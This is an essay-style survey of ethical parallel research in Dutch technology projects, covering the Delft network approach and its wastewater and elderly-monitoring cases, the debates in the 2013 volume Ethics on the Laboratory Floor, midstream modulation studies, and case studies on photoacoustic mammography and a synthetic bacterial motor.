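# Ethics on the Laboratory Floor and ethical parallel research in the Netherlands

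## How Dutch ethicists came to work alongside research projects

Ethical parallel research is ethical research that runs alongside a technical project, in close cooperation with the scientists and engineers, so that its results can still influence their work. Dutch research funders began paying for it in the 2000s. In 2013 the philosophers Simone van der Burg and Tsjalling Swierstra published *Ethics on the Laboratory Floor* (Palgrave Macmillan), a collection in which Dutch and other European authors say what an ethicist in a laboratory should do, report cases, and criticise the idea.

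The practice responds to a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can say much about its effects, but hard to change once those effects are plain, because by then it has become entangled with everything around it. Technology assessment, which began as advice to politicians about the impacts of new technologies, faced this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, from the start. Doorn, Schuurbiers and colleagues recount in *Early Engagement and New Technologies* (2013) that the first assessors worked far from any laboratory and believed they could foresee social consequences, which proved much harder than they had thought. The field moved from prediction towards scenarios, and from informing governments towards influencing technologies while engineers were still making them.

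A more recent related approach is ELSI research, the study of the ethical, legal and social implications of a science, which funders usually pay for as part of that science's own programme. Even with this funding, an ethicist may arrive after the engineers have finished, with a verdict that no one can use, or arrive early and fill the gap in knowledge with speculation about devices that are unlikely ever to exist. Van der Burg (2008), in *Imagining the Future of Photoacoustic Mammography*, was wary of both problems and cited the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who wanted ethicists to drop far-fetched cases and examine the visions that actually underlie current research.

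Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the Normative Challenges Posed by Technology's 'Soft' Impacts*, calls an impact hard when people can quantify it, agree that it is a harm, and trace it directly to the technology, as with pollution that damages people's health. Soft impacts are changes in values, experiences, relations and responsibilities that fail at least one of these tests, because they are hard to measure, people disagree about whether they are bad, or users help to bring them about. The worry that Facebook makes a travesty of friendship fails all three. Engineers and policymakers accept some accountability for hard impacts, but nobody tends to take responsibility for soft ones. In Swierstra's view, this division largely reflects what powerful parties are willing to answer for, and it changes over time. Being "unnatural" once counted as an obvious harm and being unsustainable hardly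 registered, while engineers today see it more or less the other way round. The 2013 volume leans towards soft impacts (its *Introduction* (2013) is subtitled *How soft impacts require tough thinking*), whereas the earliest Dutch parallel research dealt mostly with risks.

### The funders

STW, the main Dutch public funder of technology research, tried the idea in a pilot of four projects. The pilot was running by March 2008, when van der Burg submitted her article about one of them, a University of Twente study of photoacoustic mammography, which uses light and sound to detect breast tumours. She does not name the other three. She reports the reasoning that researchers can act on criticism of a technology only while they are still working on it, so an ethicist who is present at that stage might help improve it.

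Van der Burg herself doubted whether this was realistic. By the time the ethicist arrives, the researchers have written a plan, the funder has selected it, and the team is responsible for reaching its goals. After she leaves, a producer takes over, and her questions may have no effect on the product unless someone keeps raising them. The researchers also expected her to judge them and feared that she would tell them to stop.

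Other Dutch programmes placed social research alongside the science in different ways. The genomics programme had the Centre for Society and Genomics, later the CSG Centre for Society and the Life Sciences, whose staff mapped the social, legal and ethical issues around the life sciences and involved researchers, policymakers and lay citizens in discussing them. In NanoNed, the national nanotechnology programme, Arie Rip of the University of Twente led a group that developed constructive technology assessment for emerging technologies. This method brings developers and other parties together during development to anticipate and influence a technology's effects. In the later NanoNextNL consortium, Doorn and colleagues report, technology assessment received only six million of the 250 million euros, and doctoral students in nanoscience could spend three months studying the societal side of their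 topic and write it up as a thesis chapter. In 2008, NWO, the national research council, set up a "Responsible Innovation" programme in which ethicists and social scientists were to work with the technical scientists.

### The network approach

The most fully described method of parallel research came from Delft University of Technology. Zwart, van de Poel and colleagues first set it out in *A Network Approach for Distinguishing Ethical Issues in Research and Development* (2006), using a case that was under way by September 2004. Ibo van de Poel and Neelke Doorn formalised it as the Network Approach for Moral Evaluation in a 2013 chapter of *Early Engagement and New Technologies*.

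The Delft ethicists started from the idea that many ethical problems in research are not the responsibility of any one researcher. Conscientious people can each do their own job and still leave a danger unaddressed because each assumes someone else is responsible for it. Research and development now mostly happens in loose networks of universities, firms, funders and users, often without a clear hierarchy, so the ethicists made the network their unit of analysis.

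Ethicists begin by identifying the moral issues. Through interviews, documents and meetings, the ethicist works out who the actors are. An actor must be able to act deliberately, influence the network's decisions, and deal regularly with the others. Organisations qualify if they can make collective decisions. Objects do not, although some sociologists of technology treat them as actors, a view Zwart and colleagues found "philosophically and morally dubious". People who may suffer the consequences without taking part are stakeholders. The ethicist then charts who shares knowledge with whom, who pays whom, and who hopes to sell to whom, and compares the actors' agendas, or goals. Problems are likely where agendas conflict or responsibilities are unclear. Someone still has to judge whether safety, privacy, fairness or some other moral value is at stake, because no algorithm can turn this map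 into a list of ethical issues. This is one reason for involving an ethicist.

Next the participants decide, usually in a workshop, which of these issues the project must address. This step borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls. On this account, a person's moral thinking has three layers: considered judgments about particular cases, moral principles, and background theories about morality and the world. When the layers fit together, the person is in wide reflective equilibrium. People reach it by moving back and forth between the layers and revising them until they fit. Suppose an engineer says that data protection law is not the project's responsibility. Asked why, she appeals to a fair division of the work, or to a general view that effort should go where the benefits exceed the costs. A colleague answers that the team may not treat the elderly users simply as a means to a working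 prototype. They are now arguing about principles and theories as well as tasks, and either may realize that her first judgment conflicts with her other beliefs.

The aim is an overlapping consensus, an agreement that each person can support from their own moral outlook, rather than a bargain. The ethicist decides whose concerns count by asking whether someone could defend those concerns with public reasons, which do not rest on private interest alone.

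Once the group has settled the list, it assigns responsibility for the items on it. People disagree about what makes someone responsible (one person considers who could do the task most effectively, another who deserves the burden), and van de Poel and Doorn do not try to resolve that disagreement. The participants assign the tasks, discuss their disagreements at all three levels, and then reassign the tasks, repeating the process for as long as it helps.

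This standard is demanding and hard to check. At the end, the participants are supposed to judge whether the agreement fits their own equilibrium. Van de Poel and Doorn concede that people without training in political philosophy will probably find this difficult, and suggest explaining some Rawls during the meeting. But if engineers agree after an afternoon's discussion, the task list would look the same whether they had been persuaded or had compromised.

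A funder or government can judge the network itself from outside by two norms, inclusiveness and reflective learning. Inclusiveness means that the interests of all relevant stakeholders are on the agenda, but not that all of them join, which van de Poel and Doorn expect would be unworkable. They add openness to this norm because people will always dispute who is relevant. New concerns must be able to get in, experts must speak so that the others can follow, and nobody should feel discouraged from raising an unwelcome argument. Reflective learning means that someone comes to accept another party's aims as legitimate and starts to question her own goals, or the way the project has framed its problem. This goes further than discovering, for example, that the water board wants different things from the laboratory, which she could use just to get her own way.

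### The wastewater reactor

Conventional biological sewage plants take up a lot of land, partly because the sludge settles slowly in separate tanks. A group at Delft's Kluyver Laboratory found conditions in which the bacteria grow in dense granules that sink quickly. The developers hoped that each granule would have zones with and without oxygen, so that one reactor could do the whole treatment. The laboratory reactor held three litres and ran on synthetic wastewater. The next steps were a pilot plant of 1.5 cubic metres, five hundred times the volume, at the municipal sewage works in Ede, and then a full-size plant that would discharge into surface water. Scaling up relied partly on unproven assumptions about how the granules form, and the ethicists wanted to know how the people involved dealt with uncertainty.

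Zwart and colleagues counted five actors. The Kluyver Laboratory did the research and the engineering firm DHV ran the pilot with it. STOWA, the water boards' research foundation, and STW put up money, and the water board Vallei & Eem hosted the plant. Some frictions were visible from the map alone: the laboratory wanted to publish, for instance, while DHV would rather keep the engineering knowledge to itself. (The ethicists' own grant came from an NWO programme on ethics, research and policy, according to *Ethical aspects of upscaling an innovative water treatment technology*, a project page of 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities. Zwart and colleagues thank STW for it as well, but neither source places the project in STW's pilot of four.)

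On 13 September 2004 the ethicists brought ten sewage professionals together in an electronic brainstorming room. Five were researchers, three of them from the project. The other five, four from water boards and one from STOWA, were the users in the analysis. The group listed 83 issues, reduced them to 17 risks, scored each for probability and impact, and said whether it should be addressed during research, design or operation. They thought the worst risks were that the plant would not cope with fluctuations in the incoming sewage, that the granules would be hard to control, and that the treated water would not meet the legal standards.

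Researchers and users disagreed in ways they had not noticed. The researchers were optimistic about meeting the legal standards, while the users, who would face the fines, were sceptical. Both groups worried about *beheersbaarheid*, but for the water boards it meant that an operator can keep the plant running whatever comes in, and for the researchers it meant understanding which variables control the process. The two groups also scored risks differently. The ethicists had opened the session by defining risk as probability times impact, yet for four of the five users the two scores rose and fell together (correlations of 0.7 to 0.8), while for four of the five researchers they were nearly independent. The users may have been careless with the concepts. Zwart and colleagues also consider the possibility that the users had a different concept, in which a risk is simply something that one does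 not want to happen. Ten participants are too few to choose confidently between these explanations.

The most important finding concerned secondary emissions, substances in the treated water that the law did not yet regulate. Four of the five users assigned this risk to the research phase, which was not primarily their responsibility. Three of the five researchers assigned it to a phase for which they bore no responsibility. Yet everyone accepted some responsibility for processing the sludge, so they were not avoiding responsibility in general. The researchers reasoned that the biology resembled that of ordinary treatment plants, that the impact was negligible, and that a team that worries about every side effect will never get a new technology to work. They may have been right about the emissions, and the ethicists had no evidence that they were wrong. The ethicists objected that no one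 knew and that it was no one's job to find out. Philosophers speak of a "problem of many hands" when they cannot determine who is to blame for a harm, and in this case the problem arose before any harm had occurred.

The ethicists raised this with the engineers and made two fairly modest recommendations: to pay more attention to secondary emissions during the innovation process, and to decide deliberately who should investigate each risk and when. Two of the engineers and two of the ethicists then wrote a chapter, *Ethics in innovation* (de Kreuk, van de Poel and colleagues, 2010), which argues that every risk needs such a conscious decision, even if the decision is that it can wait. The engineers also drew up research proposals on how the reactor behaves under extreme conditions and on possible toxic compounds, and applied for funding.

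A change in what engineers propose to study is a real effect, and more than most ethics advice can be shown to achieve, but it does not itself make water cleaner. Van de Poel and Doorn say only that the ethicists' intervention was "possibly" the reason for the learning they observed. They also credit both of their cases with greater inclusiveness, which is hard to see in the reactor case. Everyone in the brainstorming room worked in sewage treatment, and Zwart and colleagues note that the public and those concerned with ecosystems, who would bear the consequences of secondary emissions, were not part of the network.

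### Monitoring elderly people

ALwEN (Ambient Assisted Living with Embedded Networks) was a larger and more awkward consortium of four universities, two industrial research institutes, a clinical partner and twelve small and medium-sized companies. The partners wanted to build wireless sensors to monitor elderly people in a care home, and took as their example a patient with the chronic lung disease COPD. The proposal made success conditional on "social acceptance", but the engineers were waiting for someone to tell them how to achieve it, and the clinicians did not know what the sensors could do.

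An ethicist observed the project for several months, interviewed 13 representatives of the partners, and chose issues they disagreed on for a workshop. The participants assigned the tasks, debated anonymously through meeting software, and then assigned the tasks again, with much more agreement the second time. Some had thought that the law on storing and accessing patients' data was outside the project's scope. By the end, all accepted some responsibility for it, at least for telling regulators that existing rules did not cover the case. They also concluded that they were doing too much fundamental research and too little experimentation, and soon afterwards met to plan more realistic experiments. The engineers changed one technical requirement for a reason much nearer the soft end of Swierstra's scale. They had not realised that patients might refuse a device if technicians kept coming round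 to service it, so they now wanted longer-lasting batteries.

Ten months later, two project members with management roles said in interviews that the ethicist had helped and that future projects should have one from start to finish. Their approval is weak evidence of lasting change. The shift towards experiments is better evidence, because the team acted on it soon after the workshop, though the published account does not cover the technology's use in people's homes.

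Van de Poel and Doorn acknowledge that the method has limits. The ethicist needs the engineers' trust and a working knowledge of their project, but must keep enough distance to criticise it. Van de Poel and Doorn recommend tact, together with clear arrangements about what she may report and the engineers' right to respond. Teams that develop military equipment or face fierce internal competition will probably not invite an ethicist. A project's own network is also a poor place to ask whether anyone should be developing the technology at all, or who in the world will have access to it. They suggest that these questions may need to be answered outside the laboratory, perhaps when funders decide what to pay for.

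## What the 2013 volume said an ethicist in the laboratory should do

Unlike the Delft ethicists, who had a single method, the contributors to *Ethics on the Laboratory Floor* did not share one view of the ethicist's job. The book opens with the editors' introduction, followed by four chapters on the ethicist's role, five case studies, and two critical chapters whose authors think that a focus on the laboratory is too narrow.

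In *Enhancing ethical reflection in the laboratory* (2013), the editors, van der Burg and Swierstra, begin with ordinary objects such as an alarm clock and a jar of peanut butter. The jar reaches the breakfast table thanks to farming skills, fertiliser, pilots' licences, roads and traffic police. Every artefact depends on practices and background conditions to fulfil its purpose, so a new one can disturb much more than it was meant to affect. The editors argue that these soft impacts should be thought through as rigorously as engineers already think through risks.

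Swierstra later explained why this is hard. Technology and morality shape each other, so a soft impact is morally ambiguous. The contraceptive pill, for example, separated sex from procreation, which contributed to the acceptance of same-sex relationships. Many people in the early 1960s would have counted that as a harm, and many now count it as a gain. Swierstra concludes that anticipating such changes requires a detailed description of current practices and the morality already in them.

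### Four accounts of the role

Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent (2013), in *Which Focus for an Ethics in Nanotechnology Laboratories?*, begins with the generous funding that national nanotechnology programmes gave ELSI research after a warning in 2003 that ethics was lagging behind the science and that the gap might derail it. She writes that this produced a list of issues, which report after report repeated with little variation: toxicity, security, privacy, human enhancement, intellectual property and global justice. She credits the list with drawing policymakers, scientists and industrialists into public debate, but does not think it amounts to ethics, because it offers no way to solve the problems on it and resembles the forecasting that companies do routinely to manage risk.

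It also drew attention to the most remote applications, such as nanorobots and immortality. Here Bensaude-Vincent borrows an argument from Alfred Nordmann. A philosopher might say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. The conditional is legitimate, but the "if" tends to drop out, leaving the suggestion that anyone who doubts today's biomedical research is complicit in murder. Ethicists who set out to examine a promise end up making it more credible, and they begin to treat the technology as inevitable, something society can only adjust to.

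Meanwhile, laboratory scientists lost interest, because a chemist who is not building nanorobots will conclude that the ethics of nanorobots is someone else's concern. The scientists who did want to take part often asked for a toolkit that would make them responsible scientists.

Bensaude-Vincent's alternative requires giving up the idea that research runs in a line from pure science through applications to products, which makes the laboratory morally neutral and leaves an ethicist nothing to do there. She argues that nanotechnology researchers care more about making things perform than about understanding them, and that competitiveness, profit and sustainability are accepted goals of their work, so values are already present in the objects on the bench. The ethicist should help the scientists make these values explicit and then evaluate them together. Making a value explicit does not show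 that it is a good one, though. Her complaint that the checklist identifies problems without resolving them would apply equally to a list of values, so a lot depends on how the evaluation is done.

Armin Grunwald, of the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe, is less worried about looking ahead. He argues that ethicists who wait for problems to appear can only help repair them. Starting earlier exposes them to the Collingridge dilemma, because little is yet known about the technology's effects. He therefore proposes that ethicists make a provisional assessment early and make it more concrete as knowledge of the technology improves.

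Grunwald says an ethicist should detect situations in which people need to reflect on their responsibility, clarify what is at issue, and offer ways of treating it, explaining the moral assumptions behind each. He thinks detection matters most, because a problem has to be noticed before anyone can treat it, and he compares the ethicist to a watchdog or a tracker dog. The Delft ethicists played this role in the wastewater case, on the issue of secondary emissions. A 2014 reviewer of the book was surprised by the watchdog comparison, since ethicists had moved into laboratories partly to stop looking over researchers' shoulders. Researchers will probably tell an ethicist less if they expect her to act as a watchdog.

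Marianne Boenink of the University of Twente thought her colleagues had spent enough time justifying laboratory ethics and should look at what they did in practice. She sorted this work into five activities: specifying, reconstructing, probing, broadening, and converging and aligning. The project on monitoring elderly people can illustrate all five. Someone had to specify what "social acceptance" meant, and the ethicist reconstructed the partners' views from interviews. The workshop was then used to probe their reasons, broaden the agenda to include regulation, and bring their judgments closer together.

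Boenink does not claim that her list is complete. The activities overlap, and an ethicist may jump ahead or go back. The list is meant to help ethicists compare their work. If they describe it in the same terms, they can pool what they learn about which activities help and in what order. In 2013 there were too few cases to learn much this way. According to the reviewer, Boenink also considered the existing efforts to stimulate researchers' reflection unproductive, although other contributors to the book make reflection a main aim.

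In *Technology Design as Experimental Ethics* (2013), Peter-Paul Verbeek wants ethicists to stop assessing technologies and start "accompanying" their development, as he had already proposed in *Accompanying Technology* (2010). He describes assessment as a kind of border control, in which the ethicist decides what may cross between technology and humanity. Verbeek thinks there is no such border, because the technologies people use help shape their perceptions, actions and moral decisions. He calls this technological mediation.

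One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which van der Burg (2012) recounts in *Material morality*, a review of his previous book. Dutch women have the scan at 20 weeks to check for Down syndrome or spina bifida. It helps fathers imagine fatherhood, but it also makes the unborn child a potential patient, and the parents may have to decide whether it should be born. They can refuse the scan, but then they are responsible for accepting the risk, so either way their position differs from that of parents before the scan existed.

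Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek (2015) argue in *Beyond checklists* that if technologies help to form people's moral standards, then the standards an ethicist brings to an assessment are not independent of technology either. Their main example is telecare, in which nurses monitor patients from a distance. Some physicians had no objection to the equipment's functions but refused to use it because part of their responsibility would pass to a telecare centre, and they did not accept this change in what it is to be a physician. But nurses who cannot see a patient cannot make hasty judgments based on the patient's looks, a benefit that an ethicist with a checklist of possible harms would miss. Verbeek therefore wants the ethicist to be "an engaged participant who brings in perspectives that might otherwise remain underrepresented".

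The last step of this argument is hasty, because we can still use our moral standards to reject a particular device even if technology played some part in the history of them all. Verbeek himself wants ethicists to help shape "good hybrids" of people and technology, and he needs some standard for calling a hybrid good. Van der Burg made a related objection in her review. She wrote that Verbeek's ethics offers little basis for keeping technology out of some part of life, such as reproduction, because he seems to presuppose that the technologies will come. Bensaude-Vincent makes much the same complaint about ELSI research.

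### Inside or outside

Grunwald needs an ethicist who can see what the team has missed and tell them so. Verbeek denies that anyone can judge technology from an external position. They do disagree, but less than it seems, because an ethicist can be external in two senses. She may be independent of the team, with her own salary and no stake in the prototype, or she may have moral standards that no technology has influenced. Verbeek's argument, if it works, shows that nobody has such standards. It does not show that an ethicist should depend on the team's goodwill. She can share the engineers' moral outlook and still be a watchdog, as long as they cannot silence her.

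Bensaude-Vincent takes a position in between. In her account, the ethicist contributes a philosophical analysis that the scientists probably wouldn't produce themselves, but everyone takes part in the moral evaluation. Boenink's five activities are compatible with either view.

The contributors also disagree about how far ethicists should consider the future. Bensaude-Vincent wants to focus on present research because speculation did so much damage to ELSI work. Grunwald accepts early expectations if the ethicist keeps revising them. Verbeek wants to know how a design will change the people who use it, which requires looking beyond the present.

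### The volume's own critics

Arie Rip, who came to the subject from constructive technology assessment, thinks ethicists claim too many questions as their own. In *Pervasive Normativity and Emerging Technologies*, Rip (2013) argues that questions about what ought to be also arise in law, political theory and governance, and less openly in economics and sociology. Some norms influence people without anyone having argued for them. The belief in progress through science, for example, disposes people to welcome an innovation in advance. Rip also resists specifying what ethicists should look for, because pressure from technology developers would turn any specification into another checklist.

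The 2014 reviewer replied that no contributor had claimed a monopoly on normative questions. That is fair to the contributors, but Rip's point also matters in practice. Moral philosophy alone would not have helped the partners in the monitoring project much when they encountered a gap in the law.

Nordmann's criticism is political. Sociologists of science had long argued that scientists make choices, which may reflect interests or ideology as well as evidence, and many people took this as an attack on science. Now, he observes, people celebrate the same idea, because those choices leave room for ethics. His example is midstream modulation, in which a social scientist or philosopher regularly questions researchers about their decisions during the research. This might lead them to consider, say, which of two materials is better for the environment. Nordmann objects to the view this encourages,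 that the technological future is simply the sum of decisions made in the laboratory. On that view, responsible innovation requires only that researchers are prudent and that citizens are prepared for whatever comes. The question of what research a society should pursue disappears, a "vanishing trick" that he thinks science policymakers welcome. He wants people to debate that question openly, as a political one.

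The reviewer liked the book and thought that the field was off to an encouraging start, though the cases were few and the contributors cited one another a good deal. But he or she questioned why the editors had included Nordmann's chapter. No contributor had proposed laboratory ethics as a substitute for ethics elsewhere, and none had said that the future is made only in laboratories. (Lotte Krabbenborg, in one of the case studies, points out that scientists act on other "floors" too.)

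The reviewer's reply shows that the contributors do not hold the view Nordmann attacks, but it does not answer his worry about policy. Whatever ethicists believe, a funder can cite their presence in the laboratory as proof that ethical issues are being dealt with. Finding out how often this happens would require studying funders, and the reply discusses only the book.

### Midstream modulation in Delft and Tempe

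Daan Schuurbiers had recently tried the method that Nordmann singled out, first in the Netherlands and then in the United States. *What happens in the Lab* (2011) describes his two studies, in the biotechnology department at Delft in the autumn of 2008 and at Arizona State University in Tempe in the spring of 2009. The Delft researchers' work included using micro-organisms to make chemicals from renewable resources, while those in Tempe studied cyanobacteria for use in bioenergy. Eight doctoral students took part. Schuurbiers followed four of them for twelve weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. The other four were controls and gave interviews only at the beginning and end.

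Erik Fisher had developed midstream modulation during three years in a laboratory. It assumes that values and assumptions already influence research unnoticed, and that a researcher may become aware of them and may then deliberately change course. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a later study that used the method, calls these stages de facto, reflexive and deliberate modulation. Schuurbiers discussed the students' decisions with them using a protocol with four headings: opportunity, considerations, alternatives and outcome. He also drew diagrams of each project, which the students corrected. He often asked very simple questions, such as "Will you repeat the gel run?", which could lead to a conversation about money, a supervisor's expectations, or what counts as a reliable result. He had no fixed list of issues, but he was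 not neutral, since he held that researchers have a moral obligation to reflect critically on their work.

Some of the changes were to ordinary laboratory practice. One student found a calculation error while rechecking his work, prompted by the conversations and an upcoming presentation. Another saw from his diagram how many lines of research he had taken on and decided that he would have to drop some. Schuurbiers also noticed that students who wore double gloves against a toxic chemical opened cupboards without taking off the outer glove. When he mentioned this while presenting his findings to the group, a heated debate followed, partly about the lab coats that hardly anyone wore. The safety rules were not new, but a few days later he heard that several people had started wearing their lab coats again.

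Schuurbiers calls this first-order learning, in which people get better at what they are already trying to do. He was more interested in second-order learning, in which they question the values and theories behind it. One Delft student had to choose whether to insert a human or a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He had discussed only technical considerations with his supervisors, but he admitted to Schuurbiers that he had chosen the mouse gene partly because he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. The two then discussed public concern and whether a gene is anything more than a sequence. The student said afterwards that he had never thought carefully about it, and that ethics "can be very boring, until you reach dangerous territory".

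In the conversations about the benefits of research, all eight students said that society benefits from research, but they found it much harder to say how it would benefit from theirs. They argued that nobody can predict which research will prove useful, so funders should leave scientists free. Yet private organisations paid for most of their projects and wanted practical applications. Schuurbiers asked how, on their view, a funder with limited money should choose between two projects. The students saw that the choice required some criterion of relevance, which contradicted their earlier argument.

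This is good support for Bensaude-Vincent's view that scientists will take an interest in ethics when it concerns the work in front of them. The students were reticent at first and became enthusiastic. But Schuurbiers found that their willingness to question the larger context depended on whether he was also useful to them in their own research, and a philosopher who arrives with an analysis of values may not be. Boenink's doubts about reflection also have some support, since Schuurbiers does not claim that the deeper conversations led to observable changes in practice, although a remark about gloves did lead to a change in the lab coats.

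The evidence is thin and comes mainly from four students, and the person who judged their progress had also spent twelve weeks talking with them. Schuurbiers had controls but does not report how their final interviews compared with those of the four students. He warns against generalising from so few people. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) pointed out that hardly anyone had examined whether the method suits industry, where companies may have less patience with a visitor who repeatedly asks for the reasons behind their work.

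In the dispute between Grunwald and Verbeek, Schuurbiers's experience favours keeping some independence. He was an engaged participant and found that this limited what he could say. An embedded ethicist is a guest and cannot let criticism spoil relations with the hosts. In a strong moral disagreement, the ethicist has no "jurisdiction". Schuurbiers does not conclude that ethicists should stay outside the laboratory, because he thinks researchers are more likely to rethink their practices with a collaborator than in response to an external critic.

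Nordmann's worry also looks reasonable given this study, though the funding conversations show that an ethicist in a laboratory can raise the political questions he feared would vanish. In a commentary on the study, *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, Brian Wynne (2011) classes midstream modulation as a form of public engagement with science. That seems generous, since the conversations were with doctoral students and no member of the public was present. Schuurbiers makes a more modest claim. He writes that researchers' existing duties often take precedence over broader ones, and that laboratory work of this kind would benefit from parallel efforts in institutions and in policy. He adds that those efforts probably need researchers who have learned to reflect on what they are doing. The students in Delft and Tempe could see the tension between their ideal of free research and the way their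 projects were funded, but they could not change how research is funded.

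## What happened in the laboratories: five case studies

Each of the five case studies in *Ethics on the Laboratory Floor* follows one technology or one kind of research. Two are Dutch: Simone van der Burg's work on photoacoustic mammography and Lotte Krabbenborg's workshops on a chip for measuring lithium. Xavier Guchet worked with French scientists and Fern Wickson with Norwegian ones. Federica Lucivero worked in the Netherlands but studied an American technology.

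### Photoacoustic mammography

Extra blood vessels form around a growing tumour. Researchers had tried to find these vessels with near-infrared light, which blood absorbs, but breast tissue scatters light so strongly that the images were blurred. The Biophysical Engineering Group at Twente, whose project was part of the STW pilot, used short pulses of light instead. Blood that absorbs a pulse warms slightly and expands, producing a sound wave that an ultrasound detector can pick up. Unlike X-ray mammography, the method uses no ionising radiation, and it compresses the breast less.

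Van der Burg wanted to say something useful about this device before it existed, without making up a future for it. She took the term "educated imagination" from the philosopher Lorraine Code. Scientists need imagination to think of a new experiment, but existing knowledge and methods limit what they take seriously, and van der Burg thought an ethicist needed similar limits. Hers came from the researchers' plans and from the medical practice where doctors would use the device.

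She began by interviewing five people at length: a postdoctoral researcher, an assistant professor, a full professor, and the radiologist and oncologist who took part in the tests on patients. They had four different futures in mind, which she wrote out and discussed with them.

In one, the device replaces some of the biopsies that show whether a lump is cancer. In another, it measures the oxygen in the blood around a tumour, which may indicate how fast the tumour is growing. The radiologist and the oncologist had little interest in this, because no treatment specifically targeted fast or slow tumours. They wanted a device that would replace the X-ray as well, both for diagnosis and for screening healthy women, and talked as if this were the only goal. Some of the scientific staff were more sceptical, because screening would work only if the device could show the extra blood vessels before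 an X-ray could detect a lump. The researchers also hoped to study glandular breasts, which are more common in younger women and in which X-rays miss up to a quarter of cancers.

All four futures compare one machine with another. Van der Burg then studied breast cancer screening itself and found a fierce dispute about whether it saves lives. In 2000 the Danish researchers Peter Gøtzsche and Ole Olsen reviewed eight trials of X-ray screening in *The Lancet* and judged six biased. In the Edinburgh trial, for example, 53% of the screened women but 26% of the controls were in the highest socioeconomic group, so the screened women might have done better even without screening. The two trials that Gøtzsche and Olsen trusted, in Canada and Malmö, found no reduction in breast cancer deaths, but more surgery and radiotherapy among the screened women. The two researchers suspected that some of this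 treatment was for false alarms, or for cancers that grew so slowly that the woman would have died of something else first.

Their critics replied that the flaws were not serious enough to discard the other trials. A Swedish study in 2002 then found 27% fewer breast cancer deaths among screened women aged 55 to 64, and 14% fewer among those aged 45 to 54. According to van der Burg, the two sides never agreed and eventually got tired of the debate.

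Some of the Twente researchers knew about the dispute, but it did not affect their work. They saw their job as overcoming the technical drawbacks of existing machines and did not feel responsible for improving screening practice.

In her last step, van der Burg asked whether each future would overcome the objections that screening saves few or no lives and harms healthy women. Replacing biopsies would spare women pain and anxiety but would not prevent deaths. Measuring oxygen would not prevent deaths either, as long as no treatment depended on the result. Screening with light might, because it avoids radiation that could cause cancer and might find tumours earlier. She therefore advised finding out first whether the device could be used for screening, rather than further developing its diagnostic abilities, which the researchers were concentrating on at the time.

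Unlike most advice in this literature, this is specific enough to disagree with. In the screening future that van der Burg preferred, the device also diagnoses, so it needs the abilities she wanted the team to set aside. A scanner that finds lumps but cannot tell which are dangerous would cause many false alarms, one of the harms the Danes had complained about. Earlier detection could also increase overtreatment by finding more slow cancers that would never have caused problems. If measuring oxygen reliably identified these cancers, some women could perhaps go without treatment. Van der Burg set oxygen measurement aside because doctors had no special treatment for slow tumours, but they can also leave such tumours untreated.

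Van der Burg's discussion of glandular breasts is more convincing. Countries with public screening, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, generally left out women under 50. Women under 35 were left out because breast cancer is rare at that age, and women in their forties because X-rays work less well on them. If engineers built a scanner that worked on glandular breasts, the reason for leaving out women in their forties would disappear, and van der Burg argues that fairness would then require health services to screen them too.

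Screening many more healthy women would use money that could otherwise shorten waiting lists for surgery or pay for the care of the terminally ill. It might also make people less carefree about their health and lead them to blame those who fall ill. These are soft impacts in Swierstra's sense, and van der Burg identifies them by starting from a fact about X-rays and glands. The fairness argument, though, assumes that screening does more good than harm. If Gøtzsche and Olsen were right, women in their forties lose nothing by being left out of a screening programme.

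Some critics thought that an ethicist in a laboratory has nothing to evaluate, because the technology does not exist yet. In a 2013 chapter for another collection, van der Burg answered them by drawing on the philosopher Alexius Meinong's theory of non-existent objects. Scientists talk meaningfully about what a future device might be able to do, and they do research to find out whether it can. She thought ethicists could evaluate the same possible capacities. Her argument shows that an early assessment can make sense, but not that it is likely to be accurate.

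Her chapter in the 2013 volume, *Co-Shaping the Life Story of a Technology*, offers a way to make it more accurate. The ethicist studies a technology's ancestors, in this case earlier work in photoacoustics and photo-optics, and uses their performance as evidence about the new device. An educated imagination now also requires thorough knowledge of similar technologies, both those in use and those that other laboratories are researching. The 2014 reviewer of the book liked the idea but objected that a new technology may not resemble its predecessors. For example, the worry about radiation from X-ray mammography does not apply to a machine that uses light, but the worry about overtreatment does, since it comes from finding tumours by any means. An ethicist therefore has to know why the older technology had a problem before expecting the new one to share it.

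The device is still experimental. According to the University of Twente's *About our Photoacoustic Labs*, the second version has undergone initial clinical studies at a hospital in Oldenzaal and will move to a university laboratory for experiments with human subjects. The university calls photoacoustic mammography a diagnostic technique, so it does not seem to have followed van der Burg's advice to put screening first. This fits her early doubt that one ethicist could change a technology. Her remedy was to involve the funders. STW and others already asked for "societal relevance" without clearly defining it, and she thought they could ask applicants how their technology would change the practice it was meant for.

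### The bacterial motor

Guchet did not ask what a technology would be used for. He coordinated Nano2E, a French project on the philosophy of nanotechnology that ran from 2010 to 2013. In *Le programme Nano2e* (2010), Bensaude-Vincent, Guchet and colleagues rejected both ELSI research and forecasts of impacts, and planned to visit laboratories and discuss texts with the scientists in joint seminars. In the *Compte-rendu de fin de projet*, his final report to the French research agency ANR, Guchet justified ignoring future uses on the grounds that scientists make and study many nano-objects without any definite application in mind.

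His case study concerns scientists who were trying to synthesise the motor that turns a bacterium's flagellum, the tail it swims with. This is almost certainly the Toulouse project that Guchet described in *Nature and Artifact in Nanotechnologies* (2009). The motor of *E. coli* contains 45 proteins, and biologists did not know how they fit together. Christophe Vieu's group planned to put the proteins responsible for rotation on a surface that imitated the bacterial membrane, let them assemble themselves, and see whether the result matched a mechanical model of the motor.

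Guchet compared this design with two alternatives. Engineers could assemble the motor piece by piece from a plan, but nobody had such a plan. They could also strip a living bacterium of its functions and give it new ones, in which case the motor would be natural and the bacterium would become an instrument. Vieu thought that his motor, if it worked, could be as natural as a bacterium's own. Guchet agreed only in part. The proteins would assemble themselves, but under conditions that the scientists had to create, so he thought that neither "natural" nor "artificial" described the result.

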